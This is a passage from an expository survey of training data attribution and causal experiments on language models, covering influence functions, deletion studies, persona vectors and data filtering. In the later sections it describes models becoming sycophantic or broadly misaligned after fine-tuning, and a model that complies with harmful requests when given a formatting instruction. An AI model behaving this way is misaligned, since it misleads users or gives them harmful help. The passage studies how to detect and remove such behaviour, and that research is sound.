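Data value embeddings are relatively fast. Wang and colleagues used them to process 668 examples per second on one graphics card, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient form of the influence function that must recompute every gradient on the final model. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because both methods took about 170 gigabytes for 1% of the Pile. The whole corpus would need around 17 terabytes for one model.

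Because exact checks on large models require so much computation, researchers have built benchmarks in which they know the right answer in advance. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They then used each method to search for the documents from which the model had learned a given fact. TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients, found about 90% of them when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. The share found by EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 70% to 45%. TracIn stayed below 35% throughout. BM25, a formula that search engines use to match words, did well because each function had a unique name.

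Much of the failure comes from the factor 1 − p, which also appears in the update rule for the target's readout row. If the finished model gives the correct value a probability of 0.99, the token that states the fact gets a factor of only 0.01, while an unimportant word with probability 0.2 gets 0.8, so the document's score is mostly noise. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, and a version of TracIn became nearly perfect on the made-up functions.

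They also checked the change to the factor by retraining on a different set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% with the new scores and 8% with the old ones. For EK-FAC, the figures were 46% and 30%. This retraining test matters more than the search results, because a document can state a fact without having much influence, such as when many others state it too.

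No method is best at every task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts, and found that simple alternatives such as word matching or an ordinary classifier sometimes did as well or better. The methods became much less accurate at finding toxic examples when the data also included safe replies to toxic requests, which resemble the toxic examples. Newer methods try to use less computation. *DABGO* (*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, 2026) makes two copies of the model, optimizes one towards the output in question and the other away from it, and compares their losses on the training texts. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each text, and the scores agreed well with the effects in models retrained from scratch.

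The choice of method can also affect which documents appear responsible. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied 12 methods to seven language models fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, hidden states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training documents another method would rank higher. When one method used gradients and the other didn't, the predictions were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even gradient methods that usually agreed on such pairs could rank the full dataset very differently.

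Disagreement on this scale means that at least some of the rankings are poor estimates of the leave-one-out effect, though agreement would not prove that a ranking is correct. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone could also abuse this disagreement by trying several methods and reporting only the one that supports the claim they want to make.

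## Testing whether the data caused the change

An influence score is a prediction of how a model would behave if its training data were different. Researchers test this prediction by comparing cases that differ in the data and in as little else as possible. They can look for such cases in an existing model or create them by changing the data and retraining.

| Design | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
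|---|---|---|
| follow two quantities across checkpoints | they change together | both depend on training time |
| compare many words or facts at one checkpoint | items with higher counts have different vectors or outputs | frequency, or another property of the items |
| the same, with adjustment for known differences | a causal effect, if the adjustment leaves out nothing important | an unmeasured difference |
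| change a co-occurrence table and recompute the vectors | the counts shape the vectors in that simple model | little, but a language model may learn differently |
| change the vectors of a trained model | the vectors affect the output | the change damages something else |
| change the text and retrain | the text affects the vectors or the output | random seed, or side effects of the edit |
| change the text, retrain, and exchange vectors between the two models | the vectors carry part of the text's effect | the exchanged parts don't fit together |

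### Two quantities that rise together

A confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In checkpoint studies, the most common one is training time.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a noun's vector moves towards its plural's because the two words appear in the same training sequences. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of joint appearances so far, followed by the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

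| Noun | Step 10,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| diode | 10; 0.21 | 20; 0.41 | 30; 0.61 |
| enzyme | 20; 0.19 | 40; 0.39 | 60; 0.59 |
| glacier | 30; 0.19 | 60; 0.39 | 90; 0.59 |
| neutrino | 40; 0.21 | 80; 0.41 | 120; 0.61 |

For each noun, the correlation between count and similarity across the checkpoints is 1. Pooling all twelve measurements gives 0.64. But at any single checkpoint, the correlation across nouns is 0. For example, "neutrino" has appeared with its plural four times as often as "diode" has, yet the similarity is the same for both. Count and similarity seemed linked because both rise with the training step.

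All the nouns in a column come from the same model at the same moment, so training time, model size, optimiser settings and random seed can't explain a difference between them, though word frequency still can. If ten joint appearances were enough to bring the vectors together and further ones added nothing, the correlation would be 0 even though the counts had mattered. To check for this, the researcher would need some nouns that had never appeared with their plurals.

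### Frequency, size, optimiser and seed

Frequent words get more updates, appear in more varied sentences and co-occur more often with almost every other word. So if "neutrino" were more similar to its plural than "diode" is to its own, the researcher would have to compare "neutrino" with an equally common noun that rarely appears with its plural.

The other three confounders matter when a study compares different models or different stages of training. The best evidence about them comes from *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models. Together with the original runs, these give ten random seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

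A model's size affects how it trains, even when the text is the same. On several tests, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in models of every size except the largest, and it fell most in the smallest. Earlier research attributes such declines to vectors that are too short for the readout. A late decline in a small model is therefore poor evidence that something was wrong with the text.

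The optimiser's settings can make vectors appear to settle. The researchers trained linear probes for seven language tasks, such as recognising parts of speech, and measured the angle between each task's probes at successive checkpoints. The angle was largest around step 2,000, when the learning rate reaches its maximum, and then shrank roughly in line with the learning rate. The vectors may have stabilised partly because the optimiser was taking smaller steps. Likewise, when He and colleagues varied the readout learning rate but kept the text the same, the timing of learning changed.

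Random seeds matter less for averages than for individual answers. Most runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy, but their answers to particular questions agreed only moderately. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between models, corrected for chance, was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. So if a model fails a question after being retrained without some document, the missing document may not be the cause.

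Two of the ten models with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in their loss and finished with much lower accuracy. A researcher who trained only one model on each of two corpora, and got one of these runs, could easily have blamed the corpus.

Repeated runs show how large a difference has to be. If the results for one corpus have a standard deviation of s across seeds, the difference between the averages of n runs on each of two corpora has a standard error of

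s × √(2/n)

If s is one percentage point, the standard error is 1.4 points with one run per corpus and 0.6 with five.

In these models the seed sets both the starting weights and how the training code shuffles documents and packs them into sequences, so the runs can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of data order. The study also reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the training curves of different model sizes. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because curves that rise and level off at similar times correlate strongly whatever the cause.

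### Adjusting for differences without retraining

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) estimated causal effects from existing models. It used BERT and related models, which fill in a missing word from the text on both sides. One hypothesis was that a model completing "Barack Obama was born in" ignores "born" and picks the place that appears most often with Obama.

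They first drew a diagram of which variables affect which, from the facts in the world to the text, the trained model and its answer. The diagram determines which confounders Z need adjustment. They then used a standard formula for the effect of setting X to a chosen value:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

This example uses invented numbers. For each subject, we compare the name that co-occurs with it most often (the top name) with the runner-up, and divide the pairs into rare and common ones.

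| | Model picks the top name | Model picks the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| rare pairs | 20% | 10% |
| common pairs | 60% | 40% |

Suppose 80% of the top names are in common pairs, but only 20% of the runners-up are. A direct comparison gives 52% against 16%, a difference of 36 points. If half of all pairs are common, the formula calculates both rates as if half of each group's names were in common pairs, which gives 40% and 25%. The difference falls to 15 points because much of the original gap came from how common the pairs were.

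Elazar and colleagues also matched each case with a similar one. "Safari" appears in the same sentence as "Apple" 269 times and as "Google" 256 times, so the two pairs are almost equally common, but only Apple is the top name. To check whether a model ignores the rest of the sentence, they included sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to". These are the estimated effects in percentage points, each for a different shortcut that the model might use:

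| Model | Repeats an exact sentence from training | Picks the name most common with the phrase | Picks the name most common with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| 25 BERT-base models with different seeds, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.4 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's data | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The last effect had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the 25 seeds, so it is not due to chance in a single run. Nor does it arise simply because the top name is the correct answer, since a model that always answered correctly would score 0.2 in the last column. The researchers also tested models with random weights, for which the true effect must be zero. These models scored between −0.1 and 0.5 in the last column but between −3.5 and 3.6 in the middle one, so ALBERT's 3.1 could be noise.

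RoBERTa had the same training text as BERT but relied on a different shortcut, perhaps because its training lacks BERT's second task of judging whether two passages belong together. So the effect of data statistics depends on both the text and the training method. It also varies between facts. Averaged over the 25 BERT models, the effect of co-occurrence with the subject was 57.7 points for manufacturers and almost zero for occupations.

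The method's weakness is that it assumes the diagram includes every important confounder, and no one can test this assumption with the same data. For instance, a subject and its top name may also appear together in more explicit sentences, and those sentences could be the real cause.

### Deleting sentences from the corpus

Changing the text avoids this assumption. *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) tests whether word2vec needs sentences with both "Lisbon" and "Portugal" to solve analogies about capitals. Korchinski and colleagues later explained the finding from this experiment.

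They set aside a fifth of the sentences in a web corpus of 3 billion tokens as a reserve. For each type of analogy, they deleted every remaining sentence that contained one of the known pairs, then trained new vectors. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the whole list, such as "Lisbon" and "Spain". In a third version, they replaced each deleted sentence with two from the reserve, each containing one of the two words, to keep the words about as frequent as before.

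| Analogy type | Full text | Pairs deleted | Any two listed words deleted | The same, with replacement sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country and capital (world) | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| family and gender | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| name and occupation | 45.1% | 41.8% | 12.0% | 34.9% |

Most analogies that had worked before the pairs were deleted still worked afterward. Average accuracy across the six types in the Google set fell from 51.9% to 43.7%. Accuracy on capitals fell more, so the sentences containing those pairs did contribute something, but the errors were often near misses. For the capital of Spain, the new vectors ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and Madrid fifth.

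The last row shows how frequency can confound a deletion experiment. The harsher deletion removed about a million sentences and cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%. With replacement sentences, accuracy was 34.9%, so about 70% of the loss came from having less text about the same words. Without that comparison, the whole loss could be taken as evidence that the model learned occupations from sentences with two of the listed words.

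### The circle of months without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues made a similar test of the circle of months in their 2026 study. They started from M*, the table of relative co-occurrence, for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia. For every pair of months, they changed the co-occurrence to the level expected by chance, which makes the entry in M* zero. They then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between them came close to the original entries that the researchers had removed. (They left "May" out when choosing the plane of the circle, because of its other meaning.)

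The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. A small invented table, with all month pairs set to zero, shows how this restores the missing information:

| | December | January | July | August | ski | beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| January | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
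| July | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| August | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| ski | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| beach | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The strongest pattern in this table has λ = 4. It gives the two winter months a coordinate of 0.58, the summer months −0.58, "ski" 1.15 and "beach" −1.15. The dot product is then 0.33 for December and January and −0.33 for December and July, although the table has a zero for both pairs. The winter months get the same coordinate because they have the same relation to "ski" and "beach".

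The researchers checked this explanation by factorising a much smaller table, with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words. The months again came out in the right order. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the order disappeared. Adding more seasonal words made the reconstruction more accurate, and accuracy improved faster than it did with words chosen at random.

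This experiment changed 144 entries in a table of 625 million, without deleting any sentences or retraining a language model. Deleting sentences would be a harsher test, because removing one that contains both "December" and "January" may also remove the word "ski".

### When deletion has no effect

After such a deletion, a researcher might find no change and conclude that the deleted text had no influence. The conclusion doesn't follow if other text carries the same information. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and either one is enough to teach it. With invented losses on a question about the fact:

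| Training data | Loss |
|---|---|
| both documents | 0.3 |
| only document A | 0.3 |
| only document B | 0.3 |
| neither | 2.0 |

Leaving either document A or document B out of training doesn't change the loss, but leaving out both raises it by 1.7. The null result for A shows only that A wasn't needed to reach this loss when B was in the corpus. Training on A may still have changed the weights, and A could have an effect in another corpus.

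An incomplete search can produce the same result. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which a language model completes texts word for word even though they never appeared verbatim in its training data. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences. A model may therefore still reproduce a passage even if researchers delete every exact copy of it from the training data.

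A null result is more informative if the researcher also shows that the experiment could have detected an effect. One way is to delete increasing amounts of related text until the behaviour changes. Another is to plant a new fact in the corpus, check that the model learns it, and then test whether finding and deleting the planted text with the same search stops the model from learning it.

### Retraining part of a run

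To save computation, some researchers repeat only part of a run. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general procedure:

1. Choose test questions that show the behaviour, such as facts that the model gets right at one checkpoint.
2. Search the text between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that might be responsible.
3. Edit or replace those documents, load the previous checkpoint with its optimiser state, and train on the edited text.
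4. Compare the new checkpoint with the original one on the same questions.

We can test whether a model learned France's capital from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France" by changing only a few words so that the names no longer appear together. Their co-occurrence can count as a cause even if it isn't the only one and accuracy doesn't fall to zero.

Nadkarni and colleagues applied the procedure to facts, gender bias and multiple-choice questions. Their results supported the link between co-occurrence and behaviour that earlier studies had found by correlation. But existing methods for finding relevant documents, whether based on co-occurrence or on a search engine's measure of relevance, did not fully account for what the models could do.

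If a researcher selects facts that the model appears to have just learned, some will be lucky guesses that any small disturbance could make wrong again, so the test needs a control. Editing the same number of unrelated documents would show how many answers change for this reason. The procedure also tests only one stretch of training, so removing mentions of a fact there may have little effect if the model had already partly learned it from earlier text.

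### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the computation needed in another way, by putting ten experiments into a single run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text. They compared the result with the original OLMo 2, which was trained the same way in all other relevant respects. They also trained models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

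One experiment put the answers to test questions in the training data. Four copies raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. This is stronger evidence that the data caused the change than a single comparison would be, because the effect of an unrelated disturbance would be unlikely to grow with the number of copies.

In another experiment, the researchers added texts about invented people and things to the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later training text. At the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. Because the facts were invented, the model couldn't have learned them from any other document, which removes the redundancy that complicates deletion experiments. However, the program set the frequency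 of the facts according to what the model had already learned, so one can't measure the effect of frequency simply by correlating it with the result.

Measuring too soon can exaggerate an effect. The probability the model assigned to a batch jumped just after it trained on that batch, and then much of the gain disappeared. An experiment that stops a few steps after the edit would miss this decline.

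The main risk of combining experiments is that one affects another. Training on mathematics problems might change how well a model remembers added facts. Before the full run, Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for such interactions by continuing to train existing checkpoints on the experimental texts, and found them negligible among these ten experiments. Two experiments that were both on gender and occupations would be much more likely to interfere with each other.

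### Suppressing a structure during training

A separate question is whether a structure inside the model matters for its behaviour. The usual test is to remove the structure from a finished model and see whether performance drops. This can be misleading because other parts of the network may have adapted to the structure, even if the model could have learned the same skill without it.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore prevented a structure from forming. In BERT, some attention heads, the units that pass information between words, come to focus on grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. In ordinary training this happened suddenly, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and accuracy on a grammar test rose soon afterwards. To find out whether the second change depended on the first, the researchers added a term to the loss:

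new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ penalises the structure, and a negative one encourages it. These are the averages for three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Ordinary loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| structure encouraged | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

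Suppressing the structure made the models worse at grammar and raised their loss. Models with the structure encouraged had an even higher loss but did as well on grammar as normal ones, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the worse grammar.

Across normally trained models with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the models' abilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to reach a certain level. If every model has enough of it, the structure could cause the abilities without its strength correlating with them. A lack of correlation at the end of training is therefore weak evidence against a causal role, as is a null result after deletion.

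The experiment shows that this structure affects grammatical ability. But the training text was the same in all four conditions, so the experiment doesn't show which sentences led the model to develop the structure.

### Do the embeddings carry the effect?

To show that certain text altered a model's output by changing its embeddings, a researcher needs to intervene on both the text and the embeddings. Biderman and colleagues changed pronouns in the training text and measured the output, while the older LSTM study removed gender from the embeddings and left the text alone. Combining the two results would not prove that the embeddings mediated the text's effect, even if both came from the same model. The pronouns might change the output through the later layers, while the embeddings affect it for reasons unrelated to the pronouns.

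A direct test starts with two copies of one checkpoint. One continues on the original text and the other on the edited text, with everything else the same. The researcher then exchanges the input embeddings between the two trained models, which gives four combinations. These invented numbers show a model's preference for a stereotype, where 0 is neutral:

| | Embeddings from original text | Embeddings from edited text |
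|---|---|---|
| other layers from original text | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| other layers from edited text | 0.35 | 0.10 |

In this example, the edit lowers the preference by 0.30 in total. Changing only the embeddings lowers it by 0.20, most of the effect, and changing only the other layers lowers it by 0.05. The remaining 0.05 appears only when both change, like the third term in the formula for a logit.

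If the number at the top right were 0.40, the embeddings alone would account for none of the change, no matter how far they had moved. The researcher could not have distinguished the two cases by comparing only the vectors and outputs of the two complete models.

Exchanging embeddings can itself disturb a model, because its layers were trained with different ones. Starting the copies from a shared checkpoint helps keep their coordinates comparable. As a control, the researcher can exchange embeddings with a third copy whose edited text has nothing to do with the stereotype. If this also lowers the preference by 0.20, the drop is probably due to damage from the exchange. In a model with tied embeddings, the exchange also changes the readout, so the test can't separate the effect of the input embeddings from that of the readout.

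One could also freeze the embeddings while the model trains on the edited text. If the effect disappears, it probably depends on the embeddings changing. If it remains, the other layers may have learned to produce it instead, so the embeddings could still be responsible for it in normal training.

The result of an intervention can also depend on the checkpoint. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) studies when it becomes possible to steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden states. It could confirm an effect only late in training, because earlier improvements might have come from the training itself. At an early checkpoint, a failed intervention may mean only that the model doesn't yet use the vectors in that way.

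### A checklist for the circle of months

Karkada and colleagues conclude that "these representational manifolds originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". Manifolds here are shapes such as the circle of months. The evidence for the claim is much stronger for word vectors than for Gemma 2 2B, the language model they examined:

| Question | Word vectors | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
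| Do the counts come from the model's own training text? | yes, Wikipedia | no, Google has not released the text |
| Could training time explain the link? | no, the vectors come from a direct calculation | the study used only the finished model, so it can't show when the circle formed |
| Could word frequency explain it? | unlikely, since M* measures co-occurrence relative to chance | not tested |
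| Could the seed or optimiser explain it? | no, the calculation uses neither | not tested, but other models have similar circles |
| Did anyone change the data? | yes, in the co-occurrence table | no |
| Is there an explanation for the null result after deletion? | yes, and the seasonal words and number words test it | not applicable |
| Did anyone change both the data and the vectors, and measure the output? | not applicable, as the model produces no text | no |

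The calculation and the altered tables together provide good evidence of causation for word vectors. The claim about Gemma is based on a similarity of shape, which fits the theory but could also have other causes.

To test whether the text causes the circle of months in a language model, researchers could train one copy on ordinary text and another on text with the month names randomly reshuffled in each document. Every month would then appear about equally often near "ski" and near "beach", so the model could no longer recover the months' order from seasonal words. If the circle were missing from the second copy in several pairs of runs with different seeds, the text would be the cause. Researchers could then swap the months' vectors between the two copies to test whether the model uses them to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

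## Selecting and filtering training data

If a model's vectors indicate that some text will teach it an unwanted behavior, a developer can remove that text before training. The developer can also use the same measurements to find text worth adding. To find out whether the vectors helped, the developer has to train a model on the changed data and compare it with models trained on data chosen in simpler ways.

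Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on 100,000 conversations without making it sycophantic, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the behaviour and decide how to score it, for instance by asking the model about bad plans and having a second model rate the flattery in its answers.
2. Find a measure of the behaviour inside the model, such as a direction in its hidden states, a linear probe or a set of sparse features.
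3. Score every conversation with this measure.
4. Remove the conversations with the highest scores, or add more like those with the lowest.
5. Retrain from the same checkpoint, with several seeds.
6. Test the new model for the behaviour and for general ability.

The developer also needs to train two control models. For the first, the developer removes the same number of conversations at random, since a model trained on less text may learn less of everything, including flattery. For the second, the developer removes the conversations that an ordinary text classifier rates worst. A classifier doesn't need access to the model's vectors, so the vectors are worth using only if they work better or take less computation.

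### Persona vectors

Much of the recent work follows *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate people). To find one, the researchers wrote pairs of instructions, one asking the model to show the trait and the other asking it to do the opposite. The model answered the same questions under both instructions, and a second model scored the answers. They discarded answers that didn't follow the instruction, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the rest at one layer, and subtracted:

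v = average hidden state with the trait − average hidden state without it

Adding a multiple of v to the hidden states while the model writes makes the trait stronger, so the direction does affect the output.

To score a training example, they compared the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given by itself. With v scaled to length 1, the projection difference is

score = v · (h of the training answer − h of the model's own answer)

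where h is again an average over the answer's tokens. In this invented example, v is (1, 0):

| Training answer | Its h | h of the model's own answer | v · h of training answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praises a hopeless business plan | (2.5, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.9) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| congratulates a student on passing an exam | (2.6, 1.2) | (2.5, 1.0) | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Both answers are warm, but the model would have congratulated the student anyway, so only the first example teaches it anything new.

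The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that openly showed a trait and on others with a narrow flaw, such as wrong medical advice. The shift in the hidden states along a trait's vector correlated strongly with the strength of that trait after fine-tuning (0.76 to 0.97). A dataset's average projection difference, which they could calculate before fine-tuning, also predicted the trait. But the shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the strength of other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so part of the relationship reflects a general change for the worse.

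The scores also separated most of the individual flawed examples from ordinary ones. In real chat data, training on the highest-scoring examples produced more of the trait than training on random ones. In some cases this held even after a language model removed the examples that visibly showed the trait, which is the study's best evidence that vectors can find text a reader would miss. For example, requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy.

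In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) explain why such a simple score works. They start with an influence function for the activation of v instead of the loss on a test text. They then replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how each text's hidden state depends on the weights. This leaves the dot product of v with the direction in which the training example pushes the hidden state, which is roughly the difference between the training answer and the model's own answer. The projection difference is therefore a crude influence function. Leaving out the model's own answer gives an even cruder score, the vector filter, which would wrongly rank the exam example first.

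The approximations save a lot of time, even without counting the inverse Hessian that the last two methods also need:

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| vector filter | 57 seconds |
| projection difference | 142 seconds |
| influence on v | 1,170 seconds |
| ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by filtering four datasets, each half flawed and half harmless, and retraining. Removing the examples with the most influence on v worked best in every case. The two scores that take little compute beat ordinary influence functions when the training text resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were much less reliable for mistakes in school mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely, perhaps because the wording of a wrong sum isn't malicious.

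Developers can find these directions before a model is finished. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character described as either harmful or harmless. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished assistant. In principle, a developer could use such a vector to screen the rest of the pretraining text, though the researchers tested only steering.

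### Gains from choosing fine-tuning data

Kowal and colleagues also tested their scores on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, it again scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Filtering greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but made the model only slightly safer in absolute terms because the full dataset did little harm.

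Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a fault in OLMo 2 7B that developers hadn't introduced deliberately. The model refused certain harmful requests until a late stage of training, when it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After that stage, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in hidden states between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched the direction of that average.

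In most of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen at random, by a language model's ratings or by a gradient method. Scores for mathematics, instruction following and unnecessary refusals did not get worse. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. However, both of the more expensive methods did better for the smallest removal tested.

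Two other changes to the data worked better than removing individual pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top pairs cut the behaviour by 78%, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing everything written by the four worst cut the behaviour by 84%.

Sparse features can help when a developer doesn't yet know which behaviour to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the features active in preferred and rejected answers to predict what a model would learn from a dataset. In Dolci, the open preference data for Olmo 3, they found signs that the data would weaken a model's safeguards, and models trained on it were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They also planted five traits, such as overconfidence, in 5% of the prompts and tried to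 stop a model from learning them. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than changing the reward, the prompt or the hidden states during training.

Results are less impressive when the goal is general ability. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses compressed hidden states to select 70,000 or 100,000 examples from 2 million. The better version of its method beat training on all the data by 0.71 and 0.61 percentage points on average, and beat an earlier hidden-state method by 1.36 and 1.54 points. The practical gain is far less training computation. *Follow the Features* (2026) ranks examples by the strength and spread of their sparse features, and includes random selection among its comparisons. This control matters because elaborate selection methods do not always beat random choice on large datasets,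 as *H-MSAE* (2026) points out.

Filtering may also leave much of the harm in place. Ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safeguards even though it looks harmless, so *DataShield* (2026) removes the riskiest 20% of it. Methods that used hidden states protected the safeguards best, but some of the resulting models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

### Comparisons with text classifiers and random removal

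Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, first tried several methods on an easy case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow flaw in the data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
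|---|---|---|
| no removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (influence function) | 71% | 12.2% |
| shift in hidden states | 68% | 6.1% |
| linear probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| language model reading the text | 97% | 0.0% |

Filtering with the EK-FAC influence function reduced misalignment by a third, but random deletion achieved most of that reduction. The method based on shifts in hidden states left more bad advice in the data than EK-FAC did, yet it halved the misalignment. The share of bad examples a filter finds is therefore a poor guide to how misaligned the model will be after retraining.

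The same methods mostly failed on seven broader habits that Olmo 3 shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling people that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples and removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the phrase any less common in the model's answers. Deleting all the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the use of bold either.

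A further experiment suggests why. When the two researchers fine-tuned the model only on programming problems, most of the habits appeared anyway. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to write like an assistant with these habits, and that almost any conversational fine-tuning data triggers this style. If so, the relevant text is in the earlier training data, and scoring the fine-tuning data could not find it. The test used a scaled-down version of the usual fine-tuning, so filtering might remove the habits more easily in a full run.

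Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, show when a text classifier stops being enough. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times for each method:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| random | about 45% |
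| most harmful according to WildGuard, a text classifier | no significant change |
| most influential according to EK-FAC | about 40% |
| least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |
| least influential according to EK-FAC | almost 55% |

Every example was harmful, so the classifier could do little except rank them by how harmful they looked. When half the examples were good advice, the classifier identified the harmful half almost perfectly and lowered misalignment about as much as EK-FAC did. Scores from inside the model therefore seem most useful for choosing among examples that look alike. The scores in this test came from gradients, and nobody has shown that projecting onto a vector would work as well here.

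A language model can also read the data and forecast what fine-tuning will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one to rate how strongly and how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour, then combined the ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour is in general. The forecast correctly ranked a random case in which the misbehaviour emerged above one in which it didn't 80% of the time, compared with at most 65% when leading models were asked directly. Removing the examples this method flagged from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, usually reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions but made little difference in open conversation.

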